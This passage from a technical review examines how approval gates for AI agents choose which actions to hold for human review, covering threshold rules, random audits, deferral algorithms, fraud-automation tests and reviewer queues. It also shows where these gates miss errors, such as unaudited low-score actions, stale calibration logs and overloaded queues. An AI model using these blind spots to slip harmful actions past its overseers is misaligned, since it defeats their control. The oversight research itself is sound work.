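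Their threshold depends only on the mean and the time of day. It falls slowly at first, when many decisions are still to come, and faster toward the end. This secures 0.7419 when all values share a distribution, compared with 0.7454 for a chooser who knows the full distribution. When values arrive in random order, it secures 0.6902, slightly more than the 0.688 earlier researchers had proved for a chooser with full knowledge. A better rule that uses full knowledge may exist, since the known upper limit in random order is about 0.724.

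Even a threshold that falls in a straight line from the average highest value to zero works fairly well, securing at least 0.6906 of that average when all values share a distribution. If the average is 9, the threshold is 6.3 after three of the ten actions, so in the running example the gate holds the 7 and misses the 9.

The mean may be hard to estimate. A disaster worth a million that happens on 1% of days adds 10,000 to the mean, but a 50-day log has about a 60% chance of missing it entirely. Wang's rule avoids this problem because its guarantee already allows for the days that the log misses. A rule based on the mean also requires scores on a consistent scale, as working backwards does.

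### One sample for a desk with several reviewers

When reviewers have different skills, the gate has to decide both which actions to hold and who could check them. If an action has the same value whichever qualified reviewer takes it, the method in *Single-Sample Prophet Inequalities Revisited* (Caramanis, Papadigenopoulos and colleagues, 2021) guarantees 1/8 of OPT from one past value per action, whatever order the actions arrive in. The previous method, by Azar, Kleinberg and Weinberg, guaranteed 1/16. It used part of the log as the observation period of a secretary rule and ignored both the rest of the log and today's values for the actions used for observation.

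If the value depends on the reviewer, a separate threshold for each one causes trouble. A single alarming action may exceed several thresholds at once and take up several reviewers, though only one of them can review it. Chawla and Dang (2026), in *Single-Sample Prophet Inequalities*, solve this in two stages:

- The gate provisionally assigns each arriving action to a reviewer, and several actions may go to the same one. The choice depends only on the past day and the action's own values. Today's other actions do not affect it, so the values on each reviewer's list remain independent.
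- A single-review threshold rule then decides which action on each reviewer's list to hold.

The method uses the log in both stages, so it splits the log between them at random. It guarantees 1/(6√3) of OPT, about 0.096, compared with 1/576 in earlier work. The guarantee also covers actions that need several reviewers at once, if the value of a team meets a condition somewhat weaker than submodularity. Less than a tenth of OPT is still a poor guarantee for a real desk, though it holds even for the worst stream and the worst order.

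The paper obtains the full 1/2 when the gate can divide the reviewer's time freely and part of a review secures the same fraction of its value. Those conditions might suit a long list of similar records, where checking half gives half the benefit, but they do not suit a command that is safe to run only once someone has read all of it.

### When the log no longer matches the present

All these guarantees assume that past and present values come from the same distributions. Suppose an operator with two reviews and four holds sets the threshold from a quiet week, with these scores:

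2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1.

The third-highest score is 2. The next week an update to the agent introduces a serious fault, and the values are

3, 4, 5, 6, 5, 4, 30, 5, 40, 6.

Every action exceeds the threshold, so the gate uses its four holds on the first four actions. The developer reviews the 5 and the 6, for a total of 11, compared with the prophet's 70.

An operator concerned about total harm should worry more about an old threshold that is too low than one that is too high, because a threshold that is too high usually does less damage. If the threshold of 6 from the earlier log stays in place during a quiet week whose highest scores are 3, the gate holds nothing and the developer's time is wasted. The gate's share of OPT is zero, but the lost value is only 6 units.

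Feng and colleagues list a result that shows how the damage from a slightly wrong distribution grows with the length of the stream. If all values are between 0 and 1 and the chooser's version of a shared distribution has an error of at most δ, the guarantee is

0.745 − 5nδ/OPT.

With 1,000 actions and an OPT of 0.5, an error of 0.00001 reduces the guarantee by 0.1, and an error of 0.0001 removes it.

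A longer log that covers both quiet and bad weeks may still not be enough, because if one fault raises many values at once, the values within a week are not independent. Azar, Kleinberg and Weinberg cite Theodore Hill and Robert Kertz's result that no rule can guarantee more than 1/n of OPT when values can be correlated arbitrarily. Keeping separate logs, such as one for ordinary days and one for days after an update, comes closer to what the theory assumes if the operator can tell in advance which kind of day it is.

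The gate can also check the log against the first few actions. If past and present scores come from the same distribution, the chance that today's first three actions all score above the third-highest of ten past scores is 10/286, or 3.5%. For the first four actions, the chance is 1.5%. In the bad week above, this warning would come after three actions, when the gate still had one hold left. A stream that always begins with its riskiest actions would set off false alarms, so the operator should compare the start of the day with the start of past days.

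Using a log as the calibration sample can be justified without assuming that the values follow any distribution. *The Secretary Problem with Independent Sampling* (Correa, Cristi and colleagues, 2020) allows arbitrary values but assumes that each action independently falls in the log with probability p and otherwise in the stream still to come. This assumption would fit a large backlog of unrelated jobs if the system had already processed a random share of them.

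For a single review in the worst order, the best threshold is the jth-highest logged value, where j is 1/(1 − p) rounded down. The gate is certain to catch the highest remaining action if exactly one of the top j actions is still to come and the next one down is in the log. This has probability

j × pʲ × (1 − p).

The gate succeeds 25% of the time when the log holds half of the actions and 35% when it holds 90%. The rate approaches 1/e (about 37%) as the log grows. If the remaining actions come in random order, the best rule's chance of success rises from 1/e with no log to about 58% with a very large one. These results require the log to be a random share of all the actions, which it is not if it ends just before a faulty update.

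### Observing first, or trusting the log only in part

An operator who distrusts the log can ignore it and use Dynkin's rule. This adapts to a change in the general level of the scores, but it doesn't help if the values rise during the day. In the bad week above, a gate with one review observes the first three actions, sets its threshold at 5, and uses its only review on the 6, before the 30 and the 40 arrive. Dynkin's guarantee assumes that the actions arrive in random order, and a fault that worsens over time violates that assumption.

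A compromise is to follow predictions until one is too inaccurate. Karisani, Daneshvaramoli and colleagues (2026), in *The Secretary Problem with Predictions and a Chosen Order*, study a chooser who has a predicted value for every item before the first one arrives. They improve a method by Fujii and Yoshida. The gate lets actions through until it reaches the one with the highest predicted value, which it holds. If an earlier action's value differs too much from its prediction, the gate switches to a version of Dynkin's rule.

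Let ε be the largest relative error of any prediction, so that a prediction of 12 for an action worth 10 has an error of 0.2. In random order, the guarantee is the larger of

0.221 and (1 − ε)/(1 + ε).

If no error exceeds 20%, the gate guarantees two thirds of OPT, and it does not need to know the size of the errors in advance. If any error exceeds about 64%, it guarantees only 0.221 of OPT, while Dynkin's rule, which ignores the predictions, guarantees 0.368. The gate has the better guarantee only if every error is below about 46%. The method can't be made fully safe, because any rule that approaches OPT when predictions are accurate can guarantee at most 0.33 of OPT when they are not.

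An operator who can schedule the actions gets a slightly better guarantee, 0.262 instead of 0.221. The rule gives the action with the highest predicted value a fixed place in the schedule and puts the rest in random order. If that action came first, the gate would commit to it before checking whether another prediction was much too low. If it came last, the gate would let every other action through while waiting for one that might be harmless.

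A past day's scores predict individual actions poorly. In the log used above, the seventh score is 7, but the seventh action in the running stream is worth 1, an error of 600%. The rule would therefore have only its minimum guarantee, although Wang's threshold works well on the same log. The log's highest score was 8 and the stream's was 9, so the log predicts the day's maximum much better than individual actions. Karisani and colleagues mention other methods that need only a prediction of the maximum. Predicting individual actions is more plausible for repeated jobs, such as a nightly database update that does nearly the same thing each time.

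### An experiment with past streams

In *Budgeted Online Active Learning with Expert Advice and Episodic Priors* (AAAI 2026), Goebel, Solow and colleagues tested thresholds based on past unlabelled streams. They studied when a vineyard manager should measure how much cold the grapevines can survive. Each measurement requires fieldwork and laboratory analysis, so the manager can make only two to five in a season, and cannot go back to measure a day that has passed.

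The system combines the forecasts of several existing models and gives more weight to those that matched earlier measurements. Each day's score is the weighted disagreement among the models, on the reasoning that a measurement is most informative when they disagree. The system divides the season into as many equal periods as there are measurements and chooses one day in each. The researchers compared four ways of choosing:

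- measuring at regular intervals;
- Dynkin's rule, applied to each period separately;
- a falling threshold based on the average of the highest scores in past seasons;
- a fixed threshold, chosen by trying many values on past seasons and keeping the one with the highest average score.

Only the last two use the log, and they need past weather but no past measurements.

The first set of tests used a crop simulator with weather from 1984 to 2023. The eight tasks were to predict leaf growth and available nitrogen for each of four crops. Each test season used the other 36 seasons as its log. The second set used cold-hardiness data for eight grape varieties from 1988 to 2022. The researchers had real measurements only every two weeks, so when the system requested a measurement for a day in between, a neural network estimated it. They evaluated the forecasts against the real measurements.

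The table shows some of the results with two measurements per season. The error is the root mean square error of the final predictions, and lower is better.

| Task | Result | Dynkin's rule | Falling threshold | Fixed threshold | Best day in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maize, leaf growth | score | 9.3 | 28.0 | 34.4 | 47.0 |
| | error | 2.47 | 2.14 | 2.23 | |
| Millet, nitrogen | score | 20.5 | 14.1 | 21.5 | 21.8 |
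| | error | 2.79 | 2.87 | 2.68 | |
| Grapes, average | score | 1.14 | 1.62 | 2.42 | 3.17 |
| | error | 1.52 | 1.52 | 1.51 | |

On average across the eight simulated tasks, Dynkin's rule got 49% of the score of the best days, the falling threshold 62% and the fixed threshold 87%. The fixed threshold probably did best because the researchers tuned it directly on past seasons, while the falling threshold uses only one average from those seasons and protects against the worst case. The differences shrank with larger budgets.

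Dynkin's rule failed in two typical ways. Sometimes the highest score came during the observation period, so the rule waited until the last day and took it, whatever its score. At other times the scores were low during observation and then rose quickly, and the rule took the first day with a slightly higher score. The second failure also made it hold the 6 in the bad week.

Higher scores led to better predictions in the simulator. Both methods that used the log had significantly lower errors than Dynkin's rule in nearly all the comparisons. For the grapes, the gain was much smaller. The fixed threshold's average score was more than twice that of Dynkin's rule, but its error was 1.51, compared with 1.52 for Dynkin's rule and 1.58 with no measurements. Goebel and colleagues attribute the small gain to noise in the real data, which limits how much any method can improve.

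The experiment supports using unlabelled logs to set thresholds even when the values are not independent, as with weather on successive days. But weather follows much the same pattern every year, while the developer of a coding agent may replace its model several times a year. The scores also measured disagreement among forecasts instead of harm. For the grapes, they were only weakly related to accuracy, which shows that a gate can select high scores very well and still gain little.

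## Learning when only reviewed actions reveal their errors

A gate can record a score for every action, and past scores are enough to set a threshold. But to check that a low score means little harm, the operator needs labels, which record whether past actions were right or wrong. For most actions, only a review produces a label, so the operator learns a lot about the actions the gate held and little about the rest. This is called selective feedback, because the decision rule determines which outcomes anyone sees.

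*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the example of bail, where a court can observe whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if the judge releases them. At an approval gate, the outcomes we know are mostly those of actions held for review. An error in an action that was let through is sometimes obvious, for instance when a website goes down, but a wrong figure in a customer database can go unnoticed for months.

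If a gate holds only high-scoring actions, reviewers therefore never see the errors among the low-scoring ones. When most of the held actions turn out to be errors, the scores look excellent, however many errors the gate let through. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) reports a case in which an AI system flagged postings that offered remote work. Its flags were correct 95% of the time, but it missed 55% of the remote postings. Checking only the flags would have revealed the few incorrect ones but none of the missed postings.

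### A blind spot and a random audit

Suppose 1,000 actions a day score below the gate's threshold. Fifty of them are permission changes, which the scoring model rates as routine although one in five is wrong. The other 950 are correct. The gate lets ten errors through every day, and reviewers who see only high-scoring actions will never find them.

The remedy is a random audit, which selects actions for review whatever their score. If the operator audits each low-scoring action with probability 2%, the reviewer checks about 20 a day. One in a hundred of the low-scoring actions is wrong, so the expected number of audits up to the first error is

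1/0.01 = 100,

which takes five days. An operator who wants a 95% chance of finding at least one error needs m audits, where 0.99^m is at most 0.05. That gives m = 299, or 15 days of auditing. By then about 150 errors have occurred, and the audits have caught about three of them.

Three errors are enough to locate the problem, because if errors were spread evenly over the low-scoring actions, the chance of all three falling among the permission changes would be 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000.

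The operator can find the blind spot sooner, without more reviews, by dividing the actions into kinds and auditing the same number of each. With ten kinds and two audits of each per day, permission changes get two audits a day instead of one, and the expected wait for the first error falls from 5 days to 2.5. To estimate the overall error rate, the operator must then weight each kind's error rate by the number of actions of that kind.

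*From Relevance to Execution Utility* (2026) tested random exploration on an agent that decides whether to call one of its skills. The agent learns whether a call was useful only if it makes the call. The experiment overrode some decisions to skip a call so that their outcomes could be observed, then measured how well the system predicted which calls were useful. Average AUROC rose with the share of overridden decisions, though results varied considerably between test splits. The comparison also did not account for the resources used by the extra calls. At a gate with a fixed review budget, each random audit takes the place of a review of a high-scoring action.

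### How many clean audits a claim needs

If the true error rate is p, the chance that m independent audits find no error is (1 − p)^m. The 95% upper limit is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/m) ≈ 3/m.

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, 2.996, rounded up. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) uses the exact formula to calculate how many audits a bank needs before it can automate a decision.

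| Audits without an error | Exact 95% upper limit | 3/m |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |

A day of 20 audits that finds no errors is therefore compatible with an error rate of nearly 14%. It takes 15 such days to rule out a blind spot as large as the one in the example. One error among the m audits raises the limit to about 4.7/m.

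Showing that the error rate is below 0.1% takes 3,000 clean audits, or 150 days at 20 audits a day. Even then, one of the 1,000 low-scoring actions each day could be wrong, and that error could delete a database. Random audits are good at finding frequent, moderate errors but are likely to miss rare, disastrous ones.

The limit also assumes that the reviewer notices every error. If the reviewer notices only a share d of them, 3/m limits only the rate of noticed errors, and the limit for all errors is about 3/(md). The testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands. If auditors did no better, 300 clean audits would rule out only error rates above roughly 7%. Audits therefore need more careful review than routine approvals.

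### Deferring under a total budget

*Online Decision Deferral under Budget Constraints* (Reid, Sühr and colleagues, 2024) combines learning and reviewing, which fixed audits keep separate. Tasks arrive one at a time, and for each the system either uses a model's decision or defers to a human. Only deferring uses up part of a total budget B. The system doesn't know in advance how good the model or the human is, so this is a bandit problem, named after slot machines, in which a player learns how well each option pays only by trying it.

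The expected quality of each decision, and the human's time, must depend on a weighted sum of the task's d known features, possibly passed through a fixed curve. The algorithm has to learn the weights:

1. For a short opening period, it picks the human or the model at random.
2. For each later task, it estimates the quality of both decisions and the human time required. It uses the optimistic end of each plausible range, so an option with little data looks attractive and gets tried.
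3. It multiplies the human's estimated time by a price, subtracts the result from the human's estimated quality, and picks the better option.
4. It raises the price after a task that uses more than the average budget per task, and lowers it after one that uses less.

The price serves the same purpose as the value of a saved review when the gate works backwards, but the algorithm learns the price instead of calculating it from known distributions.

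The guarantee measures regret against the best fixed policy that keeps to the budget on average. Over T tasks, this regret grows roughly in proportion to √T, provided that the budget B is larger than about √d × T^(3/4). This condition is demanding for a review desk. With 20 features (d = 20) and a budget that covers 5% of the tasks (B = 0.05T), it holds only after about 64 million tasks, ignoring constant factors.

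The setup also assumes more feedback than a gate usually has. When the model decides, the system always receives feedback on the outcome. In the easier version, which Reid and colleagues used for their main experiments, it receives the model's result even when the human decides. An investment provides this feedback through its return, but a wrong database entry provides none if nobody notices it.

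In one experiment, 396 people had each solved ten knapsack puzzles. A simple program did about as well on average, but it did well on different puzzles. With an unlimited budget, the algorithm learned to do better than either the people or the program alone. When the budget was a half or a quarter of the number of tasks, its loss was substantially higher because it had fewer chances to learn about the human. A second experiment used 4,800 distorted photographs that 145 people had classified. The algorithm again did much worse on the tightest budget, where it also failed to predict which classifications would take a long time.

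### Calling an expert as rarely as possible

*Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues, 2025; presented at AISTATS 2026) studies feedback closer to what a gate receives. For each query, the system either guesses the answer or asks an expert, and it gets no feedback on whether a guess was right. The paper sets no budget. It adds up penalties for expert calls and wrong guesses, then compares the total with that of an oracle who knows every answer.

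The most cautious algorithm decides on its own only when the expert's earlier answers leave no doubt. Suppose every refund up to some unknown amount is safe and every larger one is wrong. The expert has approved refunds of $20 and $80 and rejected one of $120. A refund of $50 must then be safe, so the algorithm approves it. A refund of $100 could be safe or wrong, so the algorithm sends it to the expert.

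With this rule, the system asks about a safe refund only if it is smaller or larger than every safe one so far. When refunds are independent draws from one distribution, the ith safe refund sets such a record with probability of only 2/i. For N possible answers, the expected number of expert calls over T queries is therefore at most

2N × ln(T + 1).

With two answers, this is about 28 calls for 1,000 refunds and 55 for a million. In general, no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Most calls come early, so an operator with a fixed daily budget might use it up on the first day.

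The same idea works in more dimensions if the queries with the same answer form a convex region, meaning that any point between two members also belongs to it. The system represents each query as a point and guesses an answer when the point lies within the smallest convex region around earlier points with that answer. The bound on regret then grows like (log T)^d in d dimensions, and the known regions stay tiny until the number of queries is exponential in d. Language models represent text with hundreds or thousands of numbers, so this algorithm would ask the expert almost every time.

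Two alternatives guess sooner:

- If the queries form well-separated clusters, the system can ask about every query until it has located each cluster's center, and then always guess the nearest. For N equally common answers, the regret is proportional to N log N as long as T is at most e^d. After the opening phase the system receives no more labels, so it cannot notice a later change.
- A tunable version of the cautious rule guesses when a query is much closer to one known region than to any other. This version has no proven regret bound, and its guesses can be wrong. If it guesses wrongly in some area, it may keep guessing there and never receive a correction.

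Réveillard and colleagues tested these rules on questions from the website Quora, sorted into 1,103 groups whose questions could share an answer. A correct guess earned 1 point, an expert call lost 1 and a wrong guess lost 10. The tunable rule had the lowest regret, and its lead over the next-best method grew with time. The cluster rule failed to learn the groups because each had only a few questions. However, the researchers reported the tunable rule's results using the threshold that worked best on this data, and an operator would have to choose a threshold without seeing the hidden answers.

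These results depend on queries being independent. An attacker who keeps sending refund requests from the middle of the uncertain range forces the algorithm either to call the expert nearly every time or to accept a constant chance of error. Réveillard and colleagues show that against such a sequence, every algorithm's regret grows in proportion to T.

### Controlling the rate of missed support

Random exploration can replace assumptions about where the errors lie. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that can act alone or seek support, such as a human answer or a database query. The goal is to limit the missed-support error, the share of cases in which the agent acted alone but support would have helped. Nobody can observe this share directly, because only the cases with support show whether it helped.

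If the agent knew the probability that support would help in each case, the best policy would be a threshold on that probability. The algorithm uses a score as a substitute and adjusts the threshold as it goes. It always seeks support when the score reaches the threshold, and otherwise seeks it with a small probability μ. The target for the missed-support error is α, and η sets the size of the adjustments. The threshold changes only when support turns out to have helped:

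- After a helpful case at or above the threshold, it rises by ηα.
- After a helpful case below the threshold, which only random exploration can find, it falls by η(1 − μ − α)/μ.

With α = 0.1, μ = 0.02 and η = 0.001, the rise is 0.0001 and the fall is 0.044. The fall is much larger because each helpful case found by 2% exploration represents about 50 such cases. If too many helpful cases lie below the threshold, the falls outweigh the rises, so the agent seeks support more often.

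The guarantee holds for any sequence of cases, even if the scores are poor or the agent changes. With probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the chance that the guarantee fails, the missed-support error is at most α plus an allowance that shrinks with N, the number of cases in which support would help. The main part of the allowance is

√( 8 ln(4/δ) / (μN) ).

At 95% confidence and with 2% exploration, this bound exceeds 1 for N = 1,000, so it guarantees nothing. Reducing it to 0.05 takes about 700,000 helpful cases, or about 70,000 with 20% exploration. In practice, the error may settle near its target much sooner, but the theorem does not prove that it will for a stream as short as a typical review desk's.

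Kiyani and colleagues tested the algorithm on medical diagnosis, questions about tables, household planning and difficult math problems, with three language models as agents. They first let each agent decide when to seek support, then set the algorithm's target to that agent's missed-support error. Scores learned from a representation of the task reduced the use of support in all 12 combinations of task and agent, and scores that also used the agent's confidence reduced it in 11. Scores based on confidence alone were unreliable and sometimes required far more support than the agent's own decisions. The support came from datasets, software and a stronger model, so the results do not show how well the method works with human reviewers.

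The algorithm controls the error and lets the number of reviews vary. If an update makes an agent much worse, more cases will benefit from review, and the threshold will fall to send more of them to reviewers, even if the reviewers have no time left. The algorithm also counts every missed case equally, whether the harm is an hour of lost work or a lost database.

### Authorizing automation from late labels

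Sometimes even an audit doesn't reveal an action's error at once. A bank may learn that a payment was fraudulent only when the customer disputes it weeks later. Deng asks when audits with delayed results justify automatically approving payments with low fraud scores or automatically blocking those with high scores.

Past audits cannot show how many of today's decisions are wrong without an assumption about change over time. Suppose all the audited labels are at least three days old. The records could be the same whether every payment approved today is legitimate or criminals have just found a gap and every one is fraudulent, so no calculation on the records can distinguish the two cases.

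Deng therefore asks the bank to state in advance the largest rate L at which the error rate might be rising. The bank audits payments at random with a fixed probability, whatever their score, and may automate a group of payments if

upper limit from the audits + L × average age of the audits ≤ permitted error rate.

Pooling more days lowers the first term because there are more audits, but raises the second because the audits are older on average. If labels arrive after d days and the bank pools W days of audits, their average age is d + (W − 1)/2. With a three-day delay and 25 days of audits, it is 15 days.

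One decision from Deng's tests on a dataset of online payments shows the calculation. The permitted share of fraud among approved payments was 2%. The bank had 6,643 mature audits in the low-scoring group, with 85 errors and an average age of 15.21 days. The observed error rate was 1.28%, with an upper limit of 1.906%. With L = 0, which makes no allowance for a rising error rate, this was below 2%, so the rule authorized automatic approval. It approved 2,777 payments that day, and people decided the other 490. With 308 audits, the day's reviews came to 798, or 24.4% of all payments. Of the approved payments, 1.48% later proved fraudulent. The margin was thin, because the rule would have refused this group if the bank had allowed for the error rate to rise by more than about 0.006 percentage points a day.

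The upper limit is higher than a single test would require because the bank considers many thresholds every day. A single test of a 2% limit at 95% confidence needs 149 clean audits. Deng spreads the 5% chance of a mistake over 80 candidate thresholds and all future days. Each threshold then needs 390 clean audits on the first day and 857 by day 112.

Audits also take up time that automation is meant to save. When labels arrived three days late, people reviewed 27.0% of the online payments at an audit rate of 5%, 23.2% at 10%, and 37.6% at 30%. The share was higher at 5% than at 10% because fewer audits delayed authorization, and it was highest at 30% because the audits themselves made up most of the work.

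The results depend strongly on L:

| Yearly pattern ignored: rise allowed per period, as a share of the permitted error rate | Online payments automated | Card payments automated | Bitcoin transactions automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.4% | 67.4% | 81.3% |
| 1% | 53.0% | 40.5% | 73.8% |
| 2.5% | 5.4% | 5.4% | 59.5% |
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each row of the table uses one constant rate, which is not adjusted for yearly patterns such as holiday shopping. A period is a day for the online payments, an hour for the card payments and one of the dataset's own time steps for Bitcoin, so the columns are not directly comparable.

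Understating the rate L can make the rule wrongly authorize automation much more often. In a simulation where the true error rate was just above the limit, the rule did so at most 4% of the time when L was correct, but up to 61% of the time when L was half its true value. The bank has to choose L by judgment because past audits were too sparse to provide a useful estimate.

Deng simulated the audits and delays on existing datasets, without analysts. One test failed because 99.2% of a synthetic set of account applications remained automated, although Deng had specified in advance that a large allowance for change should return them all to human review. The guarantee covers the number of errors, not their cost. Among the automatically approved card payments, fraud's share of the money was about three times its share of the number of payments.

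### What small calibration sets could not certify

A limit on the average error rate can hide a group of cases with many errors. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, try to certify accuracy for cases similar to the one at hand, which takes far more labels. Three language models debate a multiple-choice question for up to four rounds. After each round, the system finds the k most similar states of past debates and calculates

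share of those k answers that were correct − allowance for differences between the cases − allowance for chance.

It acts on the answer if this lower bound is high enough, and defers to a human if the bound is still too low after the last round.

With the study's settings, the allowance for chance is about √(3/k), where k is the number of similar cases. That is 0.15 for 128 cases and 0.08 for 512. The smallest benchmark, GPQA, had 546 graduate science questions. After the researchers set some aside for testing and for estimating the other allowance, about 218 remained for comparison. Even if all 218 were similar and the models had answered every one correctly, the bound could not exceed 88%.

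Part of this shortfall arises because the allowance is calculated with a general-purpose formula. An exact calculation at the same confidence would give a bound of about 97% for 218 correct answers out of 218. But the exact calculation would help little here, because the models got more than a quarter of these questions wrong.

Wang and colleagues chose the permitted rate of wrong actions for each benchmark from its training data. This gave rates of 77% for GPQA and 76% for MuSR, a set of 756 reasoning questions. No operator would accept rates this high, and the researchers take them as a sign that the data cannot support certification at moderate risk. Even with a permitted rate of 76%, the system acted on MuSR questions in only two of ten random splits of the data.

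On the four benchmarks with 2,395 to 8,678 questions, the system acted on 28–84% of the questions and was right on 89–97% of those. A simple confidence threshold, tuned to act equally often, was about as accurate. The advantage of the local bound is that the operator can state a permitted error rate in advance, but the guarantee holds only if the allowance for differences between cases is large enough.

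### Error rates, regret and the competitive ratio

None of these methods promises a share of the harm that the best ℓ reviews would avert.

| Method | Limit on reviews | What it guarantees | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prophet rules | ℓ reviews | A share of the prophet's averted harm | Correct values on arrival |
| Reid and colleagues | Total budget | Regret grows roughly like √T | The model's results are visible |
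| Réveillard and colleagues, cautious rule | None | Regret grows like (log T)^d | Independent queries, convex regions |
| Kiyani and colleagues | None | Missed-support error near α | Support reveals whether it helped |
| Deng | None | Error rate of automated groups below a limit | A known bound on change |
| Wang and colleagues | None | Rate of wrong actions below a limit | Similar cases have similar accuracy |

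The learning methods also assume that an expert is available whenever the rule calls one, which leaves out congestion.

A method can have a small regret but a poor competitive ratio. Suppose each of 1,000 actions earns one point if it turns out right, and ten would be wrong without review. Reviewing nothing earns 990 points and perfect reviewing earns 1,000. A method with a regret of 5 earns 99.5% of the maximum but prevents only half of the errors, so the benchmark for human review should count only what the reviews add.

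A low missed-support error can be just as misleading. Suppose reviews would help with ten actions, averting 100 units of harm for one and 1 unit for each of the others. A gate that misses only the most harmful action has a missed-support error of 10%, but it averts only 9 of the 109 units of harm. A competitive ratio would reflect that loss if the scores identify the most harmful action. If the scores are wrong, the ratio measures only how well the gate selects high-scoring actions.

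Reid and colleagues mention one earlier result that is closer to a competitive ratio. For bandit problems with a budget and an adversary who controls the outcomes, there are algorithms that guarantee a share of the best fixed policy's reward. That share shrinks in proportion to 1/log T, where T is the length of the stream, whereas the prophet guarantees do not depend on the stream's length.

An operator can split the review budget between random audits and a selection rule and still guarantee a competitive ratio. The guarantee comes from a short calculation rather than a published theorem about audits. Suppose the scores are correct and a share x of the ℓ reviews goes to random audits. If OPT is the total value of the best ℓ actions, the best (1 − x)ℓ are worth at least (1 − x) × OPT, because they are the most valuable of those ℓ. A rule with ratio ρ for the smaller budget therefore achieves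 at least ρ(1 − x) × OPT.

With 50 reviews and no audits, Alaei's formula gives a guarantee of 0.86. Five audits a day reduce it to 0.77, and 20 reduce it to 0.50. The loss is this large only if the top 50 actions are about equally valuable. If a few actions carry most of the harm, the audits displace reviews that would have prevented little harm. Five audits a day would take about 20 days on average to find the first error in the permission changes, while 20 a day would take about five. Until then, the gate would let ten errors through each day.

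## Queues, delay and tired reviewers

Under the selection rules, a budget of ℓ reviews can be used at any time of day, but real reviewers can do only a limited number each hour. If no actions arrive in an hour, that hour's capacity is lost, and if too many arrive, some have to wait. The number of reviews can also affect their quality, because reviewers tire.

### Why a cap on hours does not cap waiting

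The backlog is the number of held actions still waiting for a reviewer. It changes from one hour to the next as follows:

new backlog = max(0, old backlog + arrivals − capacity).

Suppose a reviewer can complete five reviews an hour for eight hours, and the gate holds 40 actions over the day, exactly as many as the reviewer has time for.

| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
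| Actions held | 2 | 3 | 9 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Capacity | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Backlog at the end of the hour | 0 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 5 |

The gate has kept to its budget, but five actions are still waiting in the evening. The reviewer had time for five more reviews in the first two hours, but no actions were waiting then. The action at the back of the queue after the fifth hour waits more than an hour and a half. In total, held actions wait 33 hours, or about 50 minutes each on average, not counting the overnight wait.

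Waiting time grows sharply as the reviewer's workload approaches capacity. In the simplest textbook queue, where arrivals and review times are both random, an action spends an average of 1/(capacity − arrivals) hours waiting and being reviewed. If the reviewer can handle five actions an hour, the average is one hour when four arrive per hour, two hours when 4.5 arrive, and ten hours when 4.9 arrive, even though capacity exceeds arrivals in all three cases. To limit waiting, the operator needs spare capacity or a gate that holds fewer actions for review when the queue is long.

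Hiring more reviewers only postpones overload if the load keeps growing by a percentage each year. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, measures the load as the number of submissions times the review time each one needs. If this load grows by 30% a year, doubling a fixed capacity postpones overload by just 2.6 years. Halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time left before overload. Naito writes about patent offices, courts and journals, where anyone may submit. An operator who decides how many agents to run has more control over the growth rate.

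### Weighing a review against the queue

This problem also arises in content moderation, on a much larger scale. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers. In the paper's model, software immediately keeps or removes each new post and may also send it to a queue for human review. The automatic decision stands until a person corrects it, so a late review prevents less harm than an early one.

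When an action runs first and is reviewed afterwards, such as an edit to a public web page, it can do harm while it waits for review. An action that needs approval before it runs does no harm while it waits, but the agent may have to stop working.

Let r be the expected loss per hour from the better automatic decision, and m the number of hours for which people will see the post. If a post is equally likely to do one unit of harm or one unit of good each hour, keeping and removing it both lose 0.5 an hour on average, so r = 0.5. Skipping the review loses r × m in total. Lykouris and Weng's rule sends a post to the queue when

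β × r × m ≥ Q,

where Q is the number of posts of the same type already waiting and β sets how much queueing the platform accepts. The next review goes to the type with the largest backlog, adjusted for how quickly people can review that type.

With K types of post, the rule sets β = 1/√(Km), where m is the longest lifetime. For two types that both last 100 hours, β is about 0.071. A post from a type with r = 0.5 joins the queue if at most three posts of that type are waiting, and one from a type with r = 0.1 joins only if none are. A fixed threshold on r would send the same posts to reviewers whether the queue was empty or full.

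The choice of β balances two losses. For steady arrivals and staffing, and leaving out constant factors, the argument is as follows.

1. A type's queue never exceeds βrm + 1, because the rule stops adding to it. Over K types, the loss from waiting is therefore at most about Kβm + K per period.
2. The loss from skipped reviews exceeds that of an ideal planner by at most 1/β per period. This planner knows the arrival rates and staffing, and its reviews happen at once.
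3. With β = 1/√(Km), Kβm and 1/β both equal √(Km).

The total excess is therefore about √(Km) + K per period. Lykouris and Weng also show that in some settings every deterministic rule that stays the same over time has an excess of at least √m/6.

Simpler policies do much worse when posts last a long time. Suppose one post arrives each period and the reviewer finishes a review with probability one half each period. With no human review, the platform loses rm/2 more per period than the planner. If it sends every post to the reviewer, the queue grows by about half a post per period until most posts expire before review, and the platform loses at least rm/6 more per period than the planner. For m = 10,000, m/6 is about 1,700, while √m is 100.

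Lykouris and Weng tested the rule in a simulation of 500,000 periods in which staffing repeatedly fell from nine reviewers to two. The rule's average loss stayed close to the planner's. A policy that used the actual arrival rates and staffing but not the current queue did much worse. The simulated reviewers made no mistakes, so the test shows only how well the rule handles congestion.

Congestion can also worsen the problem of selective feedback. In one of Lykouris and Weng's examples, 95% of videos are harmful, but reviewers see only text posts because that queue is always longer. The software gets no labels for the videos and leaves them all up. Lykouris and Weng propose a separate queue that holds one post at a time, reserved for posts whose labels would be most informative for the software. Reviewers always serve this queue first.

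### A threshold that moves with the backlog

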